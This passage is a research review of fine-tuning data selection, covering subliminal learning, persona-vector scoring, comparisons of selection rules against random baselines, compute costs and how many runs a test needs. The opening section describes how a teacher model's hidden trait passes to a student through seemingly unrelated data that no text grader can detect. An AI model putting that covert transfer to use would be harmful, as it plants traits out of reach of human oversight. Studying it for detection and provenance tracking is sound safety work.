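A careful reader could see that the answers in the cases above were bad, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from text that appears unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with new animals. They told a teacher model that it loved wolves and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every output containing anything except numbers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 of the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9% before training.

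That figure comes from the most favourable LoRA size they tried with Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. With LoRA weights a quarter of that size, the figure was 20.8%, and with full fine-tuning the effect disappeared. The figure also fell to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. That conclusion now looks too strong, because *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) demonstrates the transfer under full fine-tuning in a small model, Pythia-160M.

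The effect occurs with ordinary instructions as well as with number lists. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher fine-tuned to count letters answered 11,000 unrelated instructions from Alpaca. A student trained on these answers became better at counting letters, though it remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait, so testing only for the teacher's trait could miss the change.

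The evidence conflicts on whether the teacher and student models must be related for transfer to occur. *Beyond Owls* and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between different base models. In the second paper, Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before training. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that teacher and student need not share their starting weights, pretraining data or architecture. In one of its two settings, the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the text alone. This may explain part of the disagreement.

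No grader of text could detect a teacher model's love of wolves in a list of numbers it wrote. A developer can instead record which model wrote each answer, what instructions it was given and how it had been trained. This record matters most when the teacher and student share a base model, because the evidence that traits transfer is strongest in that case. Selection rules such as GRAPE, which prefer answers to which the student already assigns high probability, may favour teachers that share its base model.

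### Predicting a trait from internal activity

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 using these vectors to predict which training data would shift a trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula and test it. Let $v$ be the vector, $a(x, y)$ the model's activity on instruction $x$ with the pool's answer $y$, and $y'$ the answer that the model itself would give before training. The score, called the projection difference, is

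$$s(x, y) = v^\top \bigl[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\bigr]$$

If the pool's answer measures 0.9 along the malice vector and the model's own answer measures 0.2, the score is 0.7, and training on the example should make the model more malicious. If both measure 0.9, the score is zero because the model's own answer is already as malicious as the pool's. The vector filter, a faster version, ignores the model's own answer, so it would give both examples the same score. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with the projection difference and 1,161 with influence functions.

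Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and arithmetic with mistakes. Removing the highest-scoring examples generally lowered the trained model's "evil" score, which a judge model assigns from 0 to 100. The faster methods worked well on opinions and medical advice, where the bad answers resemble the behaviour being tested. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on arithmetic mistakes, probably because a wrong sum shows little sign of malice in the model's activity, even if training on many of them has a broader effect.

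Two other results support the idea that a model's state before fine-tuning contains useful information. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors form early in pretraining and still work after later training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores on those questions afterward.

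Kowal and colleagues also tried the scores on ordinary data, the English part of OpenAssistant. Volunteers wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant, and about 2–3% of the whole collection is toxic. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and measured both its skill in conversation and its evil score.

| Training data | Conversation skill | Evil score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 38 | 0.5 |
| Everything | 67 | 2.3 |
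| Safest 5% according to the vector filter | 67 | 0.8 |

The full set and the safest 5% are equal on skill, so a developer who looked only at skill would have no reason to prefer either. The evil scores are low in all three cases, and both scores generally rose with the amount of data, so some of the difference may come from training on less data. The vector filter also measures only the trait its vector represents, and a low evil score does not show whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

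## Comparison with random selection at equal data and equal cost

People who invent a selection rule usually test it on one or two pools, with settings they chose themselves. Other groups have since compared many of these rules with random selection on new pools, and most found little or no advantage.

In a comparison at equal data, the selection method and random selection train on the same number of examples. In a comparison at equal cost, they use the same total compute for scoring and training. Random selection can then train on more examples because it uses no compute for scoring.

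### Four rules on four pools

Diddee and Ippolito (2025), in *Chasing Random*, compared random selection with AlpaGasus, DEITA, IFD and taking the longest answers. They used four pools: Alpaca, Dolly, 196,000 Evol-Instruct examples and 88,000 examples from FLAN. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B in over 60 configurations, with budgets from 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

On AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge compared each model's answers with those of models trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples, with a correction for length. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and its lead shrank by nearly 15% when the number of examples rose from 5,000 to 10,000. On Dolly, IFD was the best rule at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000, so choosing a rule from the smaller trial would have been a mistake for the larger one. Some of that reversal may be noise, because Dolly has only 15,000 examples and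 any two sets of 10,000 share at least half their examples.

Other benchmarks gave different rankings. Random selection did worse than all four rules on MMLU but was competitive on an average of seven tests that included MMLU. Scores on IFEval and AlpacaEval were almost unrelated at 1,000 examples, and at 10,000 the rules that did better on one tended to do slightly worse on the other. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which of two answers follows an instruction, training on the full pool beat training on any subset. A developer could therefore support almost any of these rules by choosing the right benchmark.

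### Sampling only from rejected examples

A rule that fails to beat random selection may still pick good examples. To check this, Diddee and Ippolito added a "strict random" baseline, which samples only from examples that none of the four rules placed in its top 10,000.

Suppose the four lists for Alpaca together cover 28,000 of its 52,000 examples. Strict random selection would draw only from the other 24,000, which no rule had chosen. An ordinary random set of 1,000 would contain about 540 examples that at least one rule had chosen.

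In most of the evaluations, strict random selection, which excludes the examples that the rules choose, did worse than every other method, including ordinary random selection. The chosen examples therefore seem to be more useful than the rejected ones. But an ordinary random set already contains many of the better examples, and a model may need only some of them. Excluding the rules' choices could also remove whole kinds of example, such as long explanations, so the worse results may come partly from poorer coverage.

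### Six rules on much larger pools

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, who are not the group that developed LESS, tested six rules that need no grades from a stronger model. Two were LESS and IFD. The others were:

- cross-entropy, which takes the examples with the highest loss;
- SelectIT, which has models rate each example and favours high ratings that they give confidently and consistently;
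- DiverseEvol, which adds the examples farthest from those already chosen;
- ZIP, which looks for a set that a compression program can shrink only a little, because such a set contains little repetition.

One pool was OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples from 16 sources. The other was WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, of which they used about 440,000 in English. They chose 10,000 examples with each rule and drew five random sets of the same size. The table shows averages over tests of reasoning, arithmetic, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

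| Method | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random, average of five | 58.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| Random, worst to best | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
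| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Whole pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

Of the 24 results for the rules, five are better than the best random set and ten are worse than the worst random set. If each rule were equivalent to another random draw, about four results would fall in each group. In this experiment, the rules were therefore more likely to worsen results than to improve them.

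Xia and colleagues also report that no rule was significantly better than random selection (p ≥ 0.30). This adds little evidence, because their test pooled scores from different benchmarks, which for Qwen2 range from about 40 on IFEval to about 80 on arithmetic. A real gain of two points would be hard to detect with that much variation. The differences in score among the five random sets are a better guide to the noise.

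The comparison also put some of the rules at a disadvantage. LESS is meant to select data for a named task, but here its queries were 1,000 random examples from the pool, so its result is weak evidence about targeted selection. DiverseEvol normally picks examples one at a time. That would have needed over a terabyte of memory on OpenHermes, so Xia and colleagues had it pick each round's examples all at once.

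At 50,000 examples, DiverseEvol beat the random average by 2.5 points with Qwen2 on OpenHermes, and ZIP beat it by 1.6 points with Qwen2 on WildChat. With Llama-3 on WildChat, both did worse than all five random sets.

Xia and colleagues had more success selecting by length. They sorted the pool into clusters and took the longest examples from each, in proportion to the cluster's size. With 10,000 examples, Llama-3 scored 56.2 on OpenHermes and 55.5 on WildChat, both higher than with any random set. Qwen2 scored 58.2 and 58.6, about the same as with random selection or slightly worse. But long examples contain more tokens, so the selected sets had more training text than random sets with the same number of examples. A random set with the same number of tokens would have been a fairer comparison.

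### A predicted gain of two points

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They scored each reasoning trace for its structure, giving most weight to backtracking, and kept the top 15,607 of 62,562. Before the experiment, they predicted that training on this set would beat training on a random set of the same size by more than 2 points. Training on the selected traces gave a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random set and 69.5 for all the traces.

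They conclude that data selection does nothing, but their own measurements of noise make this hard to support. When they trained one configuration three times and changed only the random seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 4.4 points. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about this many runs per method:

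$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma = 4.4$ and $\Delta = 2$, the test would need about 100 runs with the selected set and 100 with the random one. Three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, but even at 2.3, the lower end of the paper's 95% interval, it would need 28 runs per method. The result doesn't support the prediction, but it can't rule out a gain of 2 points.

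This amount of noise may be unusual. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured it on one large Qwen model and one Greek benchmark. Most of the drop in the bad run came from logic problems and answers in the wrong format. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, scores for the random sets differed by at most 2.4 points, even though both the examples and the training runs varied.

### RDS+ on the Tülu pools

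The strongest evidence for selection comes from Ivison and colleagues, who tested selection rules on the rebuilt Tülu pools. Most rules failed to beat random selection there too, but RDS+, the rule based on hidden states, beat it at every size tested, from 10,000 to 2.5 million examples.

The table shows average scores over seven tests. In the first column, each targeted rule selected a separate training set for each test, while in the other two, each rule selected one set for all seven. The first two columns show results for Llama-2-7B, and the third for Llama-3.1-8B.

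| Method | 10,000 from 5.8 million (Tülu 2) | 326,000 from 5.8 million (Tülu 2) | 939,000 from 4.8 million (Tülu 3) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RDS+ | 50.5 | 50.9 | 76.1 |
| GTR-base embeddings | 46.4 | 48.0 | – |
| Balanced random | 41.1 | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| Uniform random | 40.7 | 44.5 | 74.6 |
| IFD | 35.8 | 35.7 | – |
| Highest perplexity | 30.4 | 36.6 | – |
| The developers' own training set | – | 49.5 | 73.3 |

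A larger pool helped some selection rules and hurt others. When the pool grew from 200,000 examples to 5.8 million, the average for RDS+ at 10,000 examples rose from 46.4 to 50.5, while the average for IFD fell from 38.7 to 35.8. A larger pool contains closer matches to each query, which helps a rule that looks for matches. It probably also contains more strange or faulty examples with extreme difficulty scores.

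The RDS+ lead over balanced random selection depends heavily on a few tests. At 10,000 examples, almost two thirds of the 9.4-point lead comes from AlpacaEval (53.5 for RDS+ against 29.0 for random) and GSM8K (33.9 against 16.5). At 326,000 examples, the lead is 3.4 points with GSM8K and 1.7 without it. At 939,000, it is 1.4 points with AlpacaEval and about half a point without it.

Ivison and colleagues trained each RDS+ model once, while the random scores are averages over three runs, each with a newly drawn sample. Noise is unlikely to explain a lead of 9.4 points, but it could explain a lead of 1.4 points.

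Results from other groups are mixed. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) compared selection rules on about 197,000 Tülu 2 examples, with GSM8K and HumanEval as targets. The gains over random selection were about 3 points for RDS+, 2.4 for LESS and 4.9 for the paper's own method. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) found almost no difference between RDS+ and random selection when each chose 40,000 examples from the published Tülu 3 set for Qwen2.5-7B. RDS+ averaged 67.65 over three runs and random selection averaged 67.64.

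The published Tülu 3 set was already curated, which should make a random draw from it stronger. But curation can't be the whole explanation, because Cui and colleagues chose 50,000 examples from the same set that beat both random selection and the full set at all three model sizes they tried.

### Queries that resemble the tests

RDS+ also used information that random selection did not. Its queries were the eight worked examples in the test prompt for GSM8K and 50 of the benchmark's own prompts for AlpacaEval. This is reasonable if a developer knows the task, but it makes the results weaker evidence of how RDS+ compares with random selection for training a general assistant.

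Ivison and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with queries from outside the seven tests. They used WildChat conversations and Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Pool and queries | RDS+ | Balanced random |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tülu 2, Arena Hard | 50.4 | 47.5 |
| Tülu 2, WildChat | 47.8 | 47.5 |
| Tülu 3, Arena Hard | 67.3 | 74.7 |

Only one of the three results is clearly better than balanced random selection. With Arena Hard queries on Tülu 3, the AlpacaEval score was 84.5, compared with 72.4 for balanced random selection, but SQuAD fell from 87.4 to 66.3 and TyDiQA from 68.8 to 49.4. Short answers taken from a passage score best on both of those tests, and training on chat-like examples may have taught the model to give longer answers. RDS+ selected examples that matched the queries, but the queries did not represent most of the tests well.

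Targeted selection can also help a lot on one task and hardly at all on others. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on examples from a pool of worked reasoning, with three seeds. On TyDiQA, the model scored 62.6 when LESS selected the examples, 51.4 when they were selected at random, and 42.0 without fine-tuning. On MMLU and BBH, LESS beat random selection by one or two points, but the untuned model scored higher than both.

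These results are consistent with those of Nayak and colleagues, who found that targeted rules helped less at larger budgets, and Pandia and colleagues, who found that random selection often beats difficulty scores.

### One budget for scoring and training

All the comparisons so far ignore the cost of scoring. Yin and Rush include it by changing the constraint in the selection problem:

$$S^* = \arg\max_{S \subseteq D}\ P(V; \theta_S) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{x \in D} C_{\text{score}}(x) \le K$$

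Here $P(V; \theta_S)$ is how well a model trained on $S$ performs on the validation set $V$, and $K$ is the total compute available. The sum covers the whole pool $D$ because a rule has to score an example before it can reject it. Choosing 1,000 examples therefore takes about as much scoring compute as choosing 10,000.

Take one forward pass of the model on one example as the unit of cost. Training on an example once then costs about 3, scoring it by perplexity costs 1, and computing its gradient costs 3. BM25 costs almost nothing. Suppose a developer chooses 5,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 and trains on them once. If a smaller model does the scoring, the cost of scoring falls in proportion to its size:

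| Scoring method | Scoring cost | Training cost | Random examples for the same total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity, same model | 100,000 | 15,000 | 38,333 |
| Perplexity, model 5 times smaller | 20,000 | 15,000 | 11,667 |
| Gradients, same model | 300,000 | 15,000 | 105,000 |
| Gradients, model 10 times smaller | 30,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

If the model being fine-tuned also computes the gradients, scoring alone takes as much compute as training on the whole pool once. LESS takes even more because of its warm-up and multiple checkpoints. Yin and Rush estimate that scoring their pool with LESS took $8.27 \times 10^{18}$ operations, about 1.8 times as many as training on it once.

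"Compute-Constrained Data Selection" compares random selection, BM25, a small embedding model, perplexity and LESS on MMLU, BBH and IFEval. It covers over 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 2.5% to 100% of a pool of about 96 million tokens. For perplexity and LESS, a 7-billion-parameter model scored the data, whatever the size of the model being trained.

LESS did best when the comparison included only training compute. When it also included the compute used to score the data, BM25 and the small embedding model did better than perplexity and LESS for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For models with 70 billion parameters, perplexity and LESS became worthwhile once the selected set exceeded 5% of the tokens.

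From these results, Yin and Rush estimate that perplexity selection pays when the trained model is about 5 times larger than the scoring model, and gradient selection when it is about 10 times larger. They fitted this curve to the results for the two smaller sizes and extended it:

$$P(k) = P_0 + (\bar P - P_0)\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\, C(k)/C(|D|)}\right)$$

$P_0$ is performance before fine-tuning, $\bar P$ is its upper limit, $C(k)$ is the total compute used to score the pool and train on $k$ examples, and $\lambda$ describes how efficiently a method turns compute into performance. The 70-billion-parameter models test the tenfold ratio directly, but Yin and Rush trained no model near the fivefold ratio.

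The curve has two weaknesses. It assumes that every method reaches the same performance once it uses the whole pool, so a subset can never be better than all the data, although subsets sometimes are. It also predicts some improvement at $k = 0$, when the developer has scored the data but not trained on any of it. The ratios should be lower when training makes several passes over the data, because each extra pass requires more training but no more scoring.

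### When the extra cost pays off

Ivison and colleagues also counted compute. By their formulas, scoring with RDS+ takes $|D| / 3k$ times as much compute as two passes of training, where $|D|$ is the number of examples in the pool and $k$ is the number selected. When 10,000 examples are selected from 5.8 million, scoring takes 194 times as much compute as training. For 326,000 examples it takes about 6 times as much, and the total compute would be enough to train on about 2.3 million random examples.

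*When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (2026) also finds that RDS+ becomes worthwhile at about 326,000 examples. The true threshold may be lower, because the formula appears to count two scoring passes where RDS+ needs only one. With one pass, the same total compute would cover 1.3 million random examples. A smaller scoring model would reduce the compute further.

Selection could save compute here because adding more random data eventually stopped improving performance. Training on the whole pool gave an average of 50.8, while training on the 326,000 examples chosen by RDS+ gave 50.9 with about 40% of the compute, including the compute used to score the data.

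One way to judge a gain from selection is to ask how many more random examples would produce it. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) reports that a good choice of selection method can lower test loss by at least as much as doubling the number of examples. If the gain only equals that from doubling, selection saves compute only when scoring the pool takes less compute than training on the additional examples. If scoring takes one forward pass per example, the pool can be at most three times the size of the selected set with one pass of training, or six times with two. Most selection experiments keep a much smaller share of the pool than these limits require.

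Zhang, Wang and Li give total costs for a pool of 50,000 examples, including five training runs with different seeds. Performance is the relative reduction in held-out loss, so higher is better.

| Method | GPU-hours | Performance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal numbers from each skill, 1,000 examples | 0.58 | 0.666 |
| Equal numbers from each skill, 5,000 examples | 2.92 | 0.678 |
| Learned numbers from each skill, 1,000 examples | 16.58 | 0.694 |
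| Whole pool | 29.17 | 0.548 |
| LESS | 70.58 | 0.548 |

LESS used more than twice as much compute as training on everything and did no better. The learned split gave the best result, but it took 29 times as much compute as an equal split for a gain of 0.028. Balanced random selection is therefore a strong choice when the pool has reliable labels for skill or source.

### Prices for a small pool

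Diddee and Ippolito converted the cost of selection into dollars, mostly from the price of renting eight graphics processors. Training on all of Alpaca cost $15.60. At the same rate, training on 10,000 examples would cost about $3, which gives these totals:

| Method | Scoring | Scoring and training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random, 10,000 examples | $0 | $3.00 |
| AlpaGasus, 10,000 examples | $12.66 | $15.66 |
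| DEITA, 10,000 examples | $33.80 | $36.80 |
| IFD, 10,000 examples | $111.15 | $114.15 |
| All 52,000 examples | $0 | $15.60 |

On the smaller pool, none of the three rules saves money on a single run, even compared with training on all of it. On the larger Evol-Instruct pool, AlpaGasus ($50) and DEITA ($130) cost less to run than training on the whole pool ($216), while IFD cost more ($427).

These prices depend heavily on software. According to the 2024 version of *Chasing Random*, DEITA took 120 minutes to score 1,000 examples with ordinary code and 2 minutes with vLLM, a library for running language models quickly. Computing the losses alone for IFD took 15 minutes per 1,000 examples, while three passes of training on 1,000 Alpaca examples took just over 2 minutes. Computing losses needs less arithmetic than training, so better code should make IFD much cheaper than $111.

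Some selection rules are slow for reasons that better code might not fix. Xia and colleagues needed five to seven days to run DiverseEvol on eight A100 GPUs, and about seven days to choose 50,000 examples with ZIP, which they ran without a GPU. They gave up on another rule, Nuggets, because it would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 A100s.

These rules often bring no reliable improvement, whatever they cost, and that is a bigger problem than the expense. A company that will serve a model to many users would pay $111 for a reliable improvement, so cost isn't always a good reason to reject a rule.

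### Reusing the scores

The calculation changes when several training runs share the same scores. Let $C_{\text{score}}$ be the price of scoring the pool, $C_{\text{full}}$ the price of training on all of it and $C_{\text{sub}}$ the price of training on the subset. Over $m$ runs, selection costs less than training on everything when

$$m > \frac{C_{\text{score}}}{C_{\text{full}} - C_{\text{sub}}}$$

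For 10,000 Alpaca examples, each run on the subset saves $12.60. AlpaGasus therefore recovers its scoring cost on the second run, DEITA on the third and IFD on the ninth. Reusing the subset reduces the improvement a rule needs to justify its cost, but it never makes the rule cheaper than random selection, which has no scoring cost.

A developer can reuse quality grades and skill labels for any student model, but a new model may need new difficulty scores. *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) labels a pool of 100,000 examples once and uses the labels for several students. Training a single model on the whole pool would take about 512 GPU-hours.

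Vectors computed for targeted selection can be reused for new tasks. Ivison and colleagues needed 87 GPU-hours to compute RDS+ vectors for the Tülu 3 pool, but comparing them with a new query set takes under an hour on an ordinary processor. LESS needs to reuse its gradients across many tasks to make up for the compute they require. With a 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, Yin and Rush estimate that LESS would match the best methods at equal compute if 10 tasks shared the gradients, and beat them if 20 did. With a 13-billion-parameter model, those estimates fall to 5 and 10 tasks on MMLU, and to 2 and 5 on IFEval.

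A developer who doesn't know which rule to use also has to pay to find out. Scoring Alpaca with AlpaGasus, DEITA and IFD would cost $157.61 in total, ten times as much as training on the whole pool. Diddee and Ippolito tried to make this search cheaper by training with LoRA, which took about half the time, but the LoRA results on IFEval did not predict which rules would do well with full fine-tuning.

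## What evidence would justify a general selection rule

A general rule would spare developers the cost of that search, but "general" can mean several things. Call one combination of model, pool, budget, target and training settings a setting $s$. Let $G_R(s)$ be the gain from rule $R$ in that setting, which is the score after training on its subset minus the score after training on a random one. A claim about a rule can then have three strengths:

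- The rule wins everywhere, so $G_R(s) > 0$ in every setting.
- The rule wins on average over a stated range of settings, so $\mathbb{E}_s[G_R(s)] > 0$.
- A guide $\pi$ says which rule to use when. It goes by things a developer can observe beforehand, such as the budget, and does better on average than any single rule: $\mathbb{E}_s[G_{\pi(s)}(s)] > \max_R \mathbb{E}_s[G_R(s)]$.

Suppose a rule scores 4 points higher than random selection on arithmetic and 1 point lower on reading. It improves the average score only if arithmetic makes up more than a fifth of the settings, so a claim about averages means little without the range of settings. If the two tasks are equally common, the rule gains 1.5 points on average. Using the rule for arithmetic and random selection for reading gains 2.

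### Two targets that reward opposite data

Imagine a pool in which half the answers are a single word and half are a page of explanation. One test accepts only one-word answers, and another accepts only explanations. Suppose a model scores $100p$ on the first test and $100(1-p)$ on the second when a share $p$ of its training examples has one-word answers. Random selection then scores about 50 on both. A rule that chooses 70% one-word answers scores 70 and 30, gaining 20 points on one test and losing 20 on the other. The two scores add up to 100 for any $p$, so no subset can beat random selection on both tests.

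A targeted rule can avoid this problem by returning a different subset for each test, provided that its queries resemble the test.

The thought experiment shows that no rule can be best for every target, but it doesn't show how often real targets conflict this sharply. Training on wrong answers probably lowers scores on both tests, so a rule that only removed them might help on a wide range of tasks. It could also be true that one rule works better than others on average, or that the best rule can be chosen from what is known about the target.

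### What to vary and what to fix

An experiment can support either of those claims only if it varies the model, pool, budget, target and training settings, because the results of earlier comparisons have reversed when budgets, pools or benchmarks changed. Four models, four pools, three budgets, five targets and two training recipes make 480 combinations. Testing a random sample of them is enough to estimate an average. If the aim is a general assistant, the tests should cover conduct as well as skill.

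A selection guide also needs to be tested on models and data pools that were not used to develop it. For example, Nayak and colleagues found a link between the budget and the best selection algorithm, but it did not hold when they changed the pool.

DataMaster, Zhou and colleagues' system, is in effect an automated guide. It beats fixed rules in most settings, which supports adapting the rule to each pool, but it might simply have better components. Giving each pool a configuration written for a different pool would distinguish these explanations. If the scores barely fell, adaptation would not explain the lead.

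Researchers should also fix the rule before they see the test results. Suppose they try ten equally good versions of a rule on a test where scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. Researchers can remove this bias by running the final version only once on targets that nobody used during development.

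### Baselines and cost

The experiment needs all four baselines: zero-shot, full-pool, random and balanced random. It needs both the full pool and a random subset because either can be the stronger one. In the answer-divergence experiments of Li and colleagues, random selection beat the full pool every time with Qwen2.5-7B, so a rule no better than random selection could still have beaten the full pool. With Llama-3-8B the full pool was stronger, so a rule could beat random selection and still be worse than training on the full pool.

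The comparison should also include a random-selection run with the same total compute as the selection method, including the compute used to select the data. Zhang and colleagues estimate that calculating gradients accounts for 99.7% of the compute needed to choose 1,000 examples with LESS and train on them. The comparison should also include fees for outside models. Zhou and colleagues put these at about $4 per selection task for DataMaster, excluding the compute needed to score the data with the target model.

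### Matched controls

A selected subset usually differs from a random one in several ways at once. It may contain longer examples, and so more training text, or draw on different sources. If training on it gives better results, any of these differences could be the reason. Researchers can separate their effects by comparing the selected subset with random subsets that match it on some properties, such as example length.

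*PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used two such controls. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, to use a tool that enlarges part of an image and another that runs Python code. The pool held 2,000 trajectories, which are complete records of a solution. Three quarters of them included at least four tool calls, and the rest answered directly. The rule ranked the tool-using trajectories by the average amount of reasoning before each call. Hu and colleagues kept 320 trajectories in total, with about a quarter of the pool's training tokens, and trained on them for four passes. The model therefore saw about as many tokens as in one pass over the full pool.

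The first control, a random subset, had exactly as many trajectories and training tokens as the selected set for each tool and for direct answers. Without this matching, 320 random trajectories would have contained about 31% less text, which would have favoured the selected set, because its trajectories average 1,353 training tokens, compared with 931 in the full pool. A second random subset also approximately matched the selected set's source datasets, number of calls and trajectory lengths. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning and answered 6,431 questions.

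| Training set | Matched to the selected set on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Full pool, one pass | Total tokens seen (approximately) | 66.24 |
| Random | Trajectories, tokens, tool mix, number of passes | 66.67 |
| Matched random | Also sources, calls and lengths (approximately) | 68.39 |
| Selected | – | 69.75 |

Training on the selected set gave a score 3.51 points higher than training on the full pool. Repeating a small random set accounts for 0.43 of those points, and the mix of sources, calls and lengths accounts for another 1.72. The remaining 1.36 points are the best estimate of what reasoning before each call adds beyond that mix.

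A developer deciding whether to use the rule should look at its 3.08-point lead over the ordinary random set, because choosing better sources is a real benefit. The matched control helps explain why the rule works, but if the rule's only advantage were choosing better sources, this comparison could make it look useless.

These differences are also uncertain. Hu and colleagues repeated the training with three seeds each for the selected set and the full pool, and the selected set's average lead fell to 2.11 points. The other two runs average a lead of about 1.4, so the main run's lead must have been unusually large. They report no repeated runs for the random controls. If those vary as much as the full-pool runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.08 points, a gap of 1.36 between single runs could easily be noise.

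In another experiment in the same paper, Hu and colleagues took the 720 trajectories chosen by a looser version of the rule and cut about half of the reasoning before each tool call. They doubled the number of training passes so that the model saw about the same total amount of reasoning. Accuracy fell from 67.92 to 65.85. This is more direct evidence that the reasoning matters, because the questions and tool calls stayed the same. But the model also saw everything else in those trajectories twice as often, which could have contributed to the drop.

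### How many runs

The formula for the number of runs in the Greek experiment used 1.28 for a 90% chance of detecting a gain. An 80% chance uses 0.84 instead, so each method needs about $15.7(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ runs to detect a gain of $\Delta$ points at the 5% significance level, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across repeated runs of the same method. If $\sigma$ is 1 point, detecting a 1-point gain takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 4. The formula assumes that $\sigma$ is known. A t-test, which estimates $\sigma$ from the same runs, needs 17 and 6 runs per method. With three runs per method, as in many of the experiments above, the formula gives at least an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is about 2.3 points or more.

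Those 16 runs would establish a gain in one setting. A claim about averages also has to allow for the gain varying between settings. If the true gain has a standard deviation of $\tau$ across settings, and each method gets $n$ runs in each one, the number of settings needed is about

$$S \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2/n}{\Delta^2}$$

For an average gain of 1 point, with $\sigma = 1$ and an assumed $\tau$ of 2, this gives:

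| Runs per method in each setting | Settings | Total runs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 48 | 96 |
| 4 | 36 | 288 |
| 16 | 33 | 1,056 |

One run in each of many settings is by far the most efficient design, because repeating runs reduces only the training noise, while most of the uncertainty comes from differences between settings. The calculation assumes the settings are independent draws from the stated range. Forty-eight settings built from the same two pools would violate this assumption and provide little evidence about a third pool.

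Showing that a rule works better at some budgets than others takes more data than showing that it works at one budget. Suppose a guide recommends a rule only for small budgets because its gain is 1 point larger there than at large budgets. Checking this means comparing two gains, so the noise comes from four averages instead of two. If the standard deviation across runs is 1 point ($\sigma = 1$), the check takes about 32 runs per method at each budget, or 128 in total.

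Anyone planning such an experiment should measure $\sigma$ first. Retraining one configuration with new seeds led Kirouane and Petrocheilos to drop five conclusions they had already written down. The only accuracy effect that survived was a 6.9-point difference between training recipes, estimated across 15 separately trained models. The language and length of the models' reasoning varied much less. All three seeds produced models that reasoned in Greek, with typical traces of 132 to 152 words, so an experiment on those outcomes would need far fewer runs.

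### Noise from the random subset

A random baseline varies because each draw contains different examples and each training run turns out differently. The replication check in the LESSER paper gives a sense of the combined effect. Zhang and colleagues retrained Llama-3.2-3B on the 1,000 examples that LESS had chosen in earlier work, and drew new random subsets of the same size. Each score is an average over three runs.

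| Test | LESS, original | LESS, same examples retrained | Random, original | Random, new subsets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TyDiQA | 66.4 | 66.1 | 53.7 | 50.7 |
| GSM8K | 34.2 | 34.0 | 29.2 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval | 56.3 | 55.4 | 59.2 | 59.9 |
| BBH | 47.6 | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 |

The random scores changed by up to 3.0 points, which is much less than LESS's lead on TyDiQA (12.7 points originally and 15.4 in the rerun). But a change of that size would be enough to create or erase many of the gains that papers on selection report.

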